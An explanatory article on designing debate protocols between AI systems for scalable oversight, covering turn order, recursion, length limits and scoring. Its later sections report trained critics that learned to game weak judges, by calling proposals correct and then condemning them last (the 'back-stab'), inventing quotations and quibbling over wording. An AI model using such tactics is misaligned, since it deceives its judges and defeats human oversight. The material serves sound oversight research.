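# Procedural rules for debates between AI systems

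## What an AI debate is and what its rules are for

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the better answer. Researchers study debate mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the idea, and most later work starts from that version.

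People can train a system by demonstration when they can do the task, and by rating its output when they can recognise good work. Neither method works when people cannot tell a bad answer from a good one. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the social sciences. The agent makes many small choices, and nobody has written down every rule it should follow. It should not, for example, calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse the most surprising one, but an expert who reads the finished paper could easily miss that it did. A second AI system might catch the flaw, but that system could be wrong or lying, so the first system needs a chance to answer. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to decide.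 The debate protocol is the full set of rules that determine who may say what and when, how the debate ends, and how the judge chooses the winner.

### The 2018 game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could simply be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses and neither can benefit by covering for its opponent.

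"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. The debaters do not list every merit of the two places. If Alice responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she has given up on Alaska and should lose.

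The debaters learn through self-play: a model plays against a copy of itself and improves from the results, as programs for chess and Go have done. The verdicts supply the training signal. To save human time, a further model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the operator can ask for an answer without running a debate. Beth Barnes, who had run debates between people at OpenAI, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript in which one side seems to win is therefore weak evidence. It counts only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms, and training has to produce debaters who do so. Irving and colleagues worry that training could go round in circles, with both copies learning honesty, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing for a while to a copy that has gone back to lying.

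The word "debate" also covers multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and settle on a final answer by consensus or a vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this round-table format from judged debate, where the participants address a third party who decides. In the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), majority voting accounts for 46.4% of the ways of settling such exchanges, and a judge's evaluation of the arguments for 13.4%. Round tables converge quickly. In the panel that *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes, one round of exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%. Such convergence would usually make a judged debate less useful, because the judge learns from the point at which the debaters disagree.

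### Why refuting a lie should be easier than telling one

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. The reasoning is that a false answer to a complicated question needs support, and that support must contain a false claim or a step that does not follow. Lying is harder because the liar has to defend all of the support, while the honest debater needs to refute only one part of it.

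The full case for an answer is like a tree of claims, objections and replies that is far too large for the judge to read. A debate follows a single path from the trunk to a leaf. If an honest debater chooses the branches and still arrives at a sound leaf, the judge has learnt something about the whole tree from a small part of it.

This works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is and can keep the debate on it until the judge sees it. A liar who can change the subject or redefine a term halfway through can avoid being refuted. The liar then has the advantage, because a false claim takes one sentence to make and may take ten to refute. For the same reason, Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough to decide the debate. In competitive debating between people, speakers are penalized for every point they don't answer. Here, if Bob makes one moving argument and one weak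 one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge should rule for Alice, even if the moving argument is still tempting.

Anyone who has watched a political debate may doubt that debate favors the truth. Barnes told Filan that she had once shared this doubt but that it now worried her less, because as far as she could see, people had never tried very hard to design debates for truthfulness. She thought a designed format could do much better than two agents exchanging free text with no rules.

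### What the game can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues support the claim with a theorem about an idealised judge, a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can compute quickly. With one debater proposing solutions, it can also settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Once an opponent, Bob, joins, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply he could make. Each further round nests another "there is a move such that, for every reply" inside the last. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

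For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the upper half has only two, so he challenges that count. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second count, and after two more splits Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and test whether 15 is prime. Narrowing 16 numbers down to one takes four splits, and narrowing down 2<sup>300</sup> numbers takes 300.

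Bob could do this only because he knew, at every split, which half held the error. For numbers of 300 binary digits, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs about 2<sup>150</sup> steps, which no computer will ever complete. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained systems to match it. When both debaters have limited computing power, a liar can offer what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find.

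The prime debate also prevents Alice from being evasive. She may only state two counts that add up to the previous count, so she cannot claim that Bob misunderstood her or bring up a different range, both of which she could do in ordinary language.

### Distracting moves and the kinds of rule

A distracting move is one that raises a debater's chance of winning without bearing on whether the disputed claim is true. Suppose the question is whether a warehouse roof can carry solar panels. The dishonest debater says it can and cites a load rating of 150 kilograms per square metre. The honest debater replies that this figure is for the new wing, and that the old roof, where the panels would go, is rated at 40. The dishonest debater answers that nobody has defined "old roof", and that the panels would pay for themselves within six years. Both remarks may be true, but they don't help the judge decide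 whether the roof can carry the panels, and the honest debater now has to use a turn to address them or leave them unanswered.

A penalty for false statements would not have caught that reply. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, make a similar point with a mathematical model in which debaters can state only true facts, one per turn, to a judge who will hear a fixed number of them. They construct a question that involves an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, both real. Until either comes up, they don't affect the judge's estimate. Once the liar reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. If there are enough such pairs, or if the fixes take several turns to establish, the judge reaches the limit and goes with a surface impression. The judge can't just dismiss these objections,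 because each would be decisive if it had no answer.

Kovařík and Carey distinguish what a designer must take as given, such as the facts of the world and the checks a judge can run, from what a designer can set: the question and the permitted answers, the language, the legal statements at each point, the stopping condition, the choice of what to check, and the rewards. Software can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeating a sentence word for word, but it takes a judge to notice when a debater repeats a point in new words. The rules of a protocol fall into seven kinds, according to the evasions they are meant to stop.

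| Kind of rule | What it settles | What a dishonest debater can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Who speaks when, and what each has seen | Save a bold claim for the last turn, when no reply can follow |
| Focus | Which claim is in dispute | Change the subject when a weak point comes up |
| Commitment | Which earlier statements still bind | Use a term in one sense now and another later |
| Argument size | How long or intricate an argument may be | Bury the flaw in more material than anyone can check |
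| Concession | What follows from accepting an opponent's point | Accept an objection and carry on as though it changed nothing |
| Ending | When the debate stops | Stall until the judge's time runs out |
| Scoring | What the judge rewards | Win on fluency or sympathy |

### The standard a set of rules must meet

A protocol succeeds if honest play wins more often than not against every dishonest strategy. This is demanding because self-play searches for whatever wins, so if a protocol fails against even one form of evasion, enough training is likely to produce debaters that use it. But honesty needs only a modest edge to be the better policy, because the game is zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey instead measure how far from the truth the winning answer can be when both debaters play optimally, and by default they take the worst case.

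The stronger reading of the standard requires a single honest strategy that beats all opponents. The weaker reading requires only that every dishonest strategy has some reply that beats it, though the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues prove the stronger version for their own protocol on a limited class of problems, and expect the stronger version to make training more stable.

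Both readings concern ideal play, which no trained system reaches. Irving and colleagues admit that they have no solid argument about near-optimal play, and they think much will depend on how far the judge values good arguments over the exposure of bad ones. The standard also covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater who slants its reports slightly to convey something unrelated to the question. Small slants don't reduce its chance of winning, but what they convey to the judge can add up over the rounds.

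### A judge who knows less and a judge who reasons less well

A judge may need help because it lacks information or because it lacks ability. Debate is meant for the second case, but in 2018 few AI systems could reason better than a person, so Irving and colleagues proposed experiments in which the debaters instead know more than the judge. In the one they ran, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, an image classifier, saw only those pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest side won 74.4% of the time. The images and the classifier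 were the same in both versions, so the difference came from whether the rules required the liar to commit to an answer.

The judge's task was easier than it would often be because the programs could not lie about a pixel. A judge who lacks only a fact can get it from a trusted source, but one who lacks ability can have every fact and still go wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first error is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows until the two sides differ over one inference: a certain object is the partner of another, there is only one such other, and nothing has more than one partner, so the object is unique. If Alice accepts the premises and denies the conclusion, the judge can rule against her without knowing what the objects are. She cannot switch to a different step,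 because she has already committed to where the *first* error is. The 2018 paper leaves it to experiments to determine whether real judges can do this reliably with terms they do not understand.

Debate's success with an uninformed judge is weak evidence that it will work with a less able one. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in reading-comprehension experiments shrank when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence. A rule requiring debaters to support their claims with verified quotations helps a judge who has not read the passage much more than one who has read it and misunderstood it.

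## Choosing the question, the sides and the order of speaking

Before a debate starts, its designer has to choose the question, who will defend which answer, and who will speak when. Any of these choices can favour the dishonest debater. Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from debates between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up in *Writeup*. One expert defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a clearly worse one, and a non-expert judge had ten minutes to choose between them. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time.

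Finding suitable puzzles was hard. A good one had to fool attentive judges while leaving the experts in no doubt, and it could not have a single decisive argument. The experts also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies failed this last requirement because videos clearly showed how the toy behaves, but nobody on the team could explain it. Other questions seemed suitable until someone tried to write the dishonest case and found that the wording allowed a reasonable argument for a different answer.

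### A better answer instead of a true one

Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge choose whoever said the most useful true thing. But it can be hard to say whether a sentence is true, even when nobody disputes the facts. In *Debate update*, a report on the following year's work, Barnes and Christiano give the old philosophical example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence is not true, but calling it false seems to suggest that France has a king with hair. Debaters who have to argue over truth can spend the whole debate on puzzles like this.

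Under their revised rules, the judge decides which of two answers to a question is better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, a debater can answer that France has no king, and the judge can prefer this to both "yes" and "no" without a theory of truth. The same rule applies to the smaller questions that each debater poses and answers to support its case, and the opponent may propose a different answer to any of them. A debater who objects that an answer is "not strictly true" can therefore be expected to offer one that is closer to the truth. The better of two answers may still be bad, so the rule relies on one debater having a good answer.

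The experts were sometimes unsure what they could assume in the physics puzzles, and Barnes and Christiano thought that even a long explanation of the question might leave some doubt. They therefore added a "question-definer", a person whom the debaters can ask what the question means and whose answers are final. The definer sees only these queries, not the debate. The definer may read other puzzles from the same book to learn which simplifications are usual, but doesn't see the answer to the puzzle in dispute, and should know about as much physics as the judge.

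These restrictions make sense if they are meant to stop the definer from accidentally deciding the debate. In one puzzle the team used, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. A debater might ask the definer whether to ignore the weight of the air. A definer who had followed the argument would know which side each reply would help, and one who knew the solution might choose the reply that led to it. The definer's authority also covers only the original question, so if a debater introduces an ambiguous term of its own, the opponent needs some other way to establish what it means.

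### Who defends which answer

The designer can assign the answers or let the debaters choose. Assigning them guarantees a disagreement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one debater gets a true statement and the other a false one, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise defend the same position in different words. But a debater may then have to argue for something it doesn't believe, and may do so badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. The debater with the true statement might therefore win only because its opponent argued weakly for a statement it didn't believe.

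In the 2018 game, debaters don't have to lie, because they may pick the same answer. Capable models often do pick the same one, and then they either agree or argue over details that don't matter.

A third arrangement, propose-critique-decide, avoids both problems. One model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The roles create the disagreement, and training improves the proposals, which the operator wants to use afterwards. But the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the proposal, so it has an incentive to argue against correct proposals too.

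Instructions to the critic do not cancel that incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In one version, the critic was prompted as an "Honest Broker" with instructions to confirm correct solutions. In another, its instructions were to give the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. It rarely conceded, though it had often done so early in training.

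### Speaking first and setting the framework

The debater who speaks first can decide how the judge thinks about the problem. In the OpenAI debates, the dishonest side often broke the question down wrongly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown.

Suppose the dishonest debater speaks first on the ice cube question and argues that the water level will fall. It says that part of the bubble takes up room below the waterline, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that escaped air no longer takes up room in the water. All three claims are true, and together they make a falling level seem obvious, but they leave out the ice above the waterline, whose meltwater makes up for the lost room. An honest debater who can only attack the claims one at a time will find nothing false in them, and it may seem to be dodging if it says that the whole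 approach is wrong.

The honest side would do better with a case of its own. In a debate about whether melting ice changes the water level, it could argue that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, that the ice melts into exactly that weight of water, and that any air in the ice weighs almost nothing, so the level stays the same. Barnes and colleagues found that debates seemed to go worse when the honest side could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when it built its own. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, also warned them that attack and defence are unequal in competitive debating.

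The solution was to make the debate symmetrical. Both debaters write an opening case at the same time, without seeing the other's, and each case contains two to four supporting claims. They then read each other's cases and write their objections, again at the same time. The judge sees both frameworks at the same time, so neither debater can make its own the default.

A dishonest debater can still offer a misleading framework under this rule, and the judge may prefer it. Barnes and Christiano therefore added another question to every round, about which answer to the main question is better given all the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can choose this as the point in dispute and argue that the true claims don't support the conclusion.

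Evidence from experiments with language models is mixed on which speaking position helps. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies a bias towards the first speaker in a round-table format, where three models answer in turn over four rounds and then vote. Only the first answer is independent, because every later speaker has read the earlier ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites evidence of the opposite bias in judged debates, towards the second speaker, as the reason for using simultaneous turns. The two findings are compatible because the first speaker at a round table influences the models that will vote, while the second speaker in a judged debate can answer a point that the judge has just read.

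Some models also do better in one format than the other. When *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* compared the two, GPT-4o did much better with simultaneous turns and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with sequential ones, though the overall ranking of models barely changed. These differences matter less in self-play, where both debaters are the same model.

Simultaneous turns have drawbacks. A judge still has to read one statement before the other, so the experiment with assigned statements also swapped their order. Debaters who can't see each other's current turn may fail to address each other's arguments, and they have to wait until the next round to reply. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* describes a similar trade-off for round tables, where speaking in parallel keeps the contributions diverse but speaking in sequence helps the group converge.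 Some systems alternate the two, which makes them more complicated to run.

### Speaking last

A debater that speaks last can hold back its best or most misleading point until its opponent can no longer answer it. Training can teach a model to exploit this last-mover advantage.

In 2026, Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and two colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with propose-critique-decide, in a project for the research training programme MATS. They used a two-turn version and a four-turn one, in which the proposer answered the critique and the critic then spoke again. The proposals became more accurate during training. With a weak judge, they were by the end better than those of a model trained without a critic, but not as good as those of a model trained on the correct answers.

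The judge's verdicts got worse, however. In the four-turn version with the weak judge, they worsened sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emphatic language. In the four-turn version, it had also learned to say at first that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to answer, and then to declare it wrong in the final turn. The researchers called this the back-stab strategy. They blamed the rules, under which the critic gained only from rejections and always had the last word.

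The researchers did only one training run for each set-up, and they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (roughly a few hundred words). The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to other settings. But the back-stab seems likely to turn up elsewhere, because it needs only a critic who speaks last and a judge who can be swayed.

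The obvious remedy is to give the proposer a final reply. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from this with their ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. When the proposer had no final reply, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. When the proposer had a final reply, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the proposer's solutions were almost as accurate as when it was trained with the ordinary judge and no reply. But the proposer also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its final reply.

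Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested the same addition in 2026 without training a model. It sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and favoured those that did best with the judge. A rebuttal made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on formal proofs. Giving the proposer a comparable amount of private reasoning instead worked less well than a rebuttal on the programming problems and puzzles, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. On proofs, private reasoning worked better. The experiment covered only 28 questions, so these differences between tasks are tentative.

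Wells and colleagues suggested simultaneous final statements as another fix. Neither side can then tailor its last turn to the other's, but both can still hold back a new claim until the end. If both do, the judge has to weigh two claims that the opposing side had no chance to answer.

### The ban on new arguments in policy debate

American policy debate, a competitive format for school and college students, deals with the advantage of speaking last by restricting what the closing speeches may contain. Two teams of two debate a resolution. The affirmative team supports it and has the burden of proof. Each speaker gives a constructive speech, which sets out arguments, and later a shorter rebuttal, which may only continue arguments already made. The judge should ignore any new argument raised in a rebuttal.

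| Speech | High school | College |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Questions from the second negative speaker | 3 | 3 |
| First negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Questions from the first affirmative speaker | 3 | 3 |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Questions from the first negative speaker | 3 | 3 |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 |
| Questions from the second affirmative speaker | 3 | 3 |
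| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 |

The affirmative opens the constructive speeches and the negative opens the rebuttals, so the affirmative speaks both first and last. In exchange, the negative gets two speeches in a row, separated only by questions. In the high school version, these two speeches total thirteen minutes, and the affirmative has five minutes to answer them in its first rebuttal. Both teams speak for the same total time.

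This rule would defeat the back-stab if the judge applied it, because a critic who had called the proposal correct in its first turn would have no objection to continue in its second. Applying the rule is difficult, though, because the judge has to tell new arguments from new replies. The first affirmative rebuttal needs new replies because it is the first chance to answer the negative's second constructive speech. A judge who is swayed by emphatic language may not be able to tell the difference. The rule also stops an honest debater from raising a real flaw it noticed late, because nobody can tell from the transcript whether the debater found the flaw late or held it back.

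A stricter rule applies from the start of the debate and requires each argument either to appear at the first opportunity or to answer something new. For example, a critic could not wait until its last turn to object to step three if that step had been there since the first turn. The rule allows late arguments when the other side has changed its case, which a plain ban on new arguments in the closing speeches may not. But both sides must set out their cases in full at the start, which limits how large a case can be.

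A reader of the report by Barnes and Christiano proposed something close to this, with each debater writing out a detailed argument that the opponent could then quote. Barnes replied that this would work and that she expected debates in practice to look much like it. But written arguments can settle only questions whose arguments are short enough to write down, and the original hope was that debate could settle questions whose full arguments are far too long to write down. If the debaters instead build the argument as they go, the rule can apply to just the claim under discussion, or a debater can be allowed to give up part of its score for another round.

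### Length limits and packing in points

Every format so far assumes some limit on the length of a turn, and that limit affects who wins. Kenton and colleagues began without a limit. The critic's turns grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. They then limited every turn except the proposed solution to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Debate training with these limits reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% for training with the judge alone, and the accuracy lasted. The team acknowledges that a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a whole argument and found that this was often too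 little to identify an unfamiliar concept precisely.

A limit on length also encourages debaters to fit more into the space. Many policy debaters speak at about 300 words a minute, or about 2,400 words in an eight-minute speech. Weak points take longer to answer than to make, so a team that makes enough of them can leave its opponents without time to reply to them all. This tactic works when judges count unanswered points as lost. It works less well if one exposed falsehood loses the debate, as Irving and colleagues wanted, because every weak point is another chance to be caught. But an opponent who has run out of space can't expose anything, so a designer who limits length probably needs to limit the number of points as well.

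Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to find the single error that changed the outcome, leave out minor issues, and stop. Training still produced a critic that quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers in a question should be real or complex. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and the critic's reward rose with each vote. A question-definer could have specified which kind of number was meant before the debate began.

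## Keeping the debate on one disputed claim

A length limit restricts how much a debater can say but not what it can talk about. Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI saw how much this matters in their first experiments, in 2019. Their debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with no rule about what a statement had to address. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of paid online workers and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was the workers' accuracy before reading anything, and the second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

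The workers rushed through the task, so the team switched to better judges who could also interact with the debaters. But even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer.

The team then stopped trying to measure small improvements over a baseline. It set its 90% target high enough that participants should feel the dishonest side was at a disadvantage. The target was also quicker to check than a statistical comparison. The team had tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because they involve concepts the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing.

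### Evasion in free text

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions or requests to look at one part of its argument. It could also pretend not to understand. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant, offered a possible meaning, and then asked a new question about why its opponent gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that it did not want to answer, so it stalled and tried to take control of the discussion.

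A judge can't simply penalise a reply like this, because an honest debater might also need to ask what a question means. But each reply of this kind leaves another question open, and judges found it hard to track which objections the debaters had addressed. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words. The judge then had to weigh one whole case against the other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

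### One claim and one objection at a time

The team's solution was recursion, which makes one disputed subclaim the whole subject of the next round. Barnes and colleagues describe the rules for each round as follows.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both support their side with a few smaller claims.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, in at most 250 characters. An objection can be to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
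3. For each objection to its own argument, a debater either concedes or challenges it. To challenge an objection is to accept that the whole debate may depend on it.
4. If at least one challenged objection remains, and the debate has not reached its maximum number of rounds, one challenged objection and the claim it attacks become the subject of the next round.
5. Otherwise, the judge decides whether the current claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this last round wins the debate.

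The third step addresses ignored questions by requiring a debater to take a position on every objection. The last step addresses changes of subject by counting only the final claim, so a debater who is losing the argument about one claim gains nothing by arguing impressively about another. Argumentation theory has a formal relevance rule with a similar aim, which a later section covers.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says there are nine.

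| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

To defend its total, the dishonest debater has to include the extra prime somewhere. If it claims five primes up to 10, it needs four more from 11 to 20. That second count is correct, so the honest debater objects only to the first. The second round then covers only the numbers up to 10, and true statements about 17 and 19 no longer help the dishonest debater. A judge could settle the dispute here by checking ten numbers, or the debaters could narrow it again to the numbers between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater could then exploit the ambiguity over whether "between" includes 5, but little else.

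This resembles the counting game from the 2018 paper, but in that game Alice had to split the range in half each time. In the OpenAI format, the debaters choose how to divide their own arguments, and a dishonest debater will look for a division that hides the error.

### True claims that support a false answer

The dishonest debater can hide the error by making every supporting claim true. It could support its total of nine primes by saying that there are four up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Both counts are right, so there is no false supporting claim to object to. It is easy to see that four and four do not make nine, but in the ice cube example from the previous section, it is much harder to see that three true claims about the air bubble fail to show that the water level will fall.

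This trick can work better in recursive debate than in free text. An honest debater writing freely could object that the overall picture was misleading. If it has to pick one of the claims to dispute in the next round, it will dispute a true one and lose both the round and the debate.

The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano later built this into every round by always including the question of which answer the round as a whole supports. The honest debater now always has something to dispute, because if the other side's answer is worse, either a supporting claim is wrong or the claims don't support the answer.

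In the ice cube debate, the honest debater would choose the standing question, and the next round would be about whether the three claims show that the level falls. The dishonest debater would then have to defend that step, and might claim that nothing else affects the level. That would turn its omission into a false statement, because the ice above the waterline melts too, and the honest debater could object to it directly.

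The dishonest debater may instead offer more true but irrelevant claims. The honest debater would then have to use the standing question again in the next round. This brings the judge closer to a decision only if the gap in the reasoning becomes easier to see each time, which the rule does not ensure.

### Who chooses the next claim

A round can end with several challenged objections, so the rules also have to settle which one comes next. Ideally, the honest debater would choose, because it could steer towards the flaw, as it can in the 2018 theory. But a designer cannot write that rule, because the debate is held to find out which answer to trust. The rule can only give the choice to a role, such as the debater who raised the objections, and a dishonest debater may hold that role.

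Barnes and colleagues had not yet decided how to choose the dispute for the next round. In their experiments they knew which debater was dishonest, so they let that debater choose, which was the assumption least favourable to the honest side. However, the dishonest debater can choose only among challenged objections. In the prime example, it would benefit from spending the next round on the numbers from 11 to 20, where its count is correct, but it can't do so because the honest debater never objected to that count. If the honest debater objects only to wrong claims and makes only sound claims itself, it has the better side of every available dispute. The dishonest debater can still pick the dispute that will confuse the judge most.

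This protection depends on the honest debater knowing which of its opponent's claims are wrong. If it carelessly objects to a claim that turns out to be true, its opponent can move the debate to that claim and defend it safely. Under this rule, the honest debater should probably make only one or two objections that it is sure of, even if it has room for more.

Barnes and Christiano suggest a compromise in which both debaters propose where the debate should go next and a random draw decides between the proposals. This procedure doesn't require anyone to know which debater is honest, and it picks the honest debater's proposal about half the time.

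Drawing at random from all the claims, disputed or not, would work much less well. Suppose an argument rests on four claims, one of them false, and the false claim rests on four more, again with one false, and so on. A random draw picks the false claim one time in four, so it would follow the error through five rounds in about one debate in a thousand. A debater who knows where the error is can pick the false claim every time it gets to choose. Most of the benefit of recursion therefore comes from what the debaters know, and it shrinks when neither can tell which claim is false.

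### Asking the same question again

Choosing at random which debater's question the next round will address creates another loophole. The dishonest debater can ask the same question in every round, and the debate returns to that question whenever the draw favors it. The debate may then go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge can understand. A limit on the number of rounds would end the debate, but perhaps at a claim still too broad for the judge to assess.

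Barnes and Christiano address this with what they call recursion payments, which require a debater to give up a small part of its score to choose the next subject. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is willing, the debate ends and the judge decides. If only one is willing, it gives up the points and chooses. If both are, a random draw picks one of them.

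Suppose that a debater gets 100 points for winning and loses 5 for choosing. After the first round, the judge is undecided, so each debater has an even chance of winning and an expected score of 50 points. One more round on the false claim would raise the honest debater's chance of winning to 90%. That gives the honest debater a reason to choose, because its expected score would rise to 85 points, even after the deduction.

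The dishonest debater wants to avoid that round. It can give up 5 points to ask the old question again, but this leaves the judge as undecided as before, and the honest debater is still willing to give up points too. The honest debater will eventually win the draw. The dishonest debater will then have a 10% chance of winning, worth 10 points, minus 5 for each time it repeated the question, so it would have done better never to repeat it.

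Deducting points for each round also works when the dishonest debater rewords its question, because the debater wastes points on any round that does not change the judge's mind. A ban on repetition would require someone to notice that the two questions are the same.

However, the fee has to suit the length of the debate. If the rules allow only one more round, the dishonest debater has an even chance of winning the draw. If it wins, it faces an undecided judge and averages 45 points after the 5-point fee, instead of 10, so the fee will not stop it from trying. With ten rounds left, it would have to win ten draws in a row, which happens about once in a thousand times, and the fees would use up the 50 points it was trying to protect.

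A larger point penalty for choosing the subject would discourage stalling near the end, but it would also apply to the honest debater. If the honest debater needs to choose the subject 20 times before the judge can check the claim, it would lose 100 points at 5 points per choice, the full value of winning. It might then stop early and leave the judge to decide a question that is still too hard. Barnes and Christiano call for only a small penalty, which seems right for long debates, but short ones may need some other protection against stalling.

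These additions also make the format harder to play. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, the team's August 2020 call for outside testers, described the rules as somewhat complicated. It asked people who wanted to train as honest debaters to commit, ideally, at least five hours a week for two months or more. AI systems may be able to learn such rules through practice, but testing the rules on people first is slower and more expensive because of the training they need.

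### How much the judge has to read

Narrowing the dispute also saves the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the saving with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well. This includes bits from both the transcript and the original data.

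The disputed question is treated as a calculation with many small steps, called gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate produces a 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate produces a 1 if at least one input is 1.

One way to debate such a calculation is to work backwards from the result. Suppose Alice says the final bit is 0, Bob says it is 1, and the last gate is an AND gate. If Alice is right, at least one of the gate's inputs must be 0, so she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob, who says the gate produced a 1, has to point to one of its inputs that is 1. They continue until they reach a single bit of the original data, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one choice for each layer of gates, plus that last bit. At each gate, the rules give the choice of input to the debater who can prove its case with a single example.

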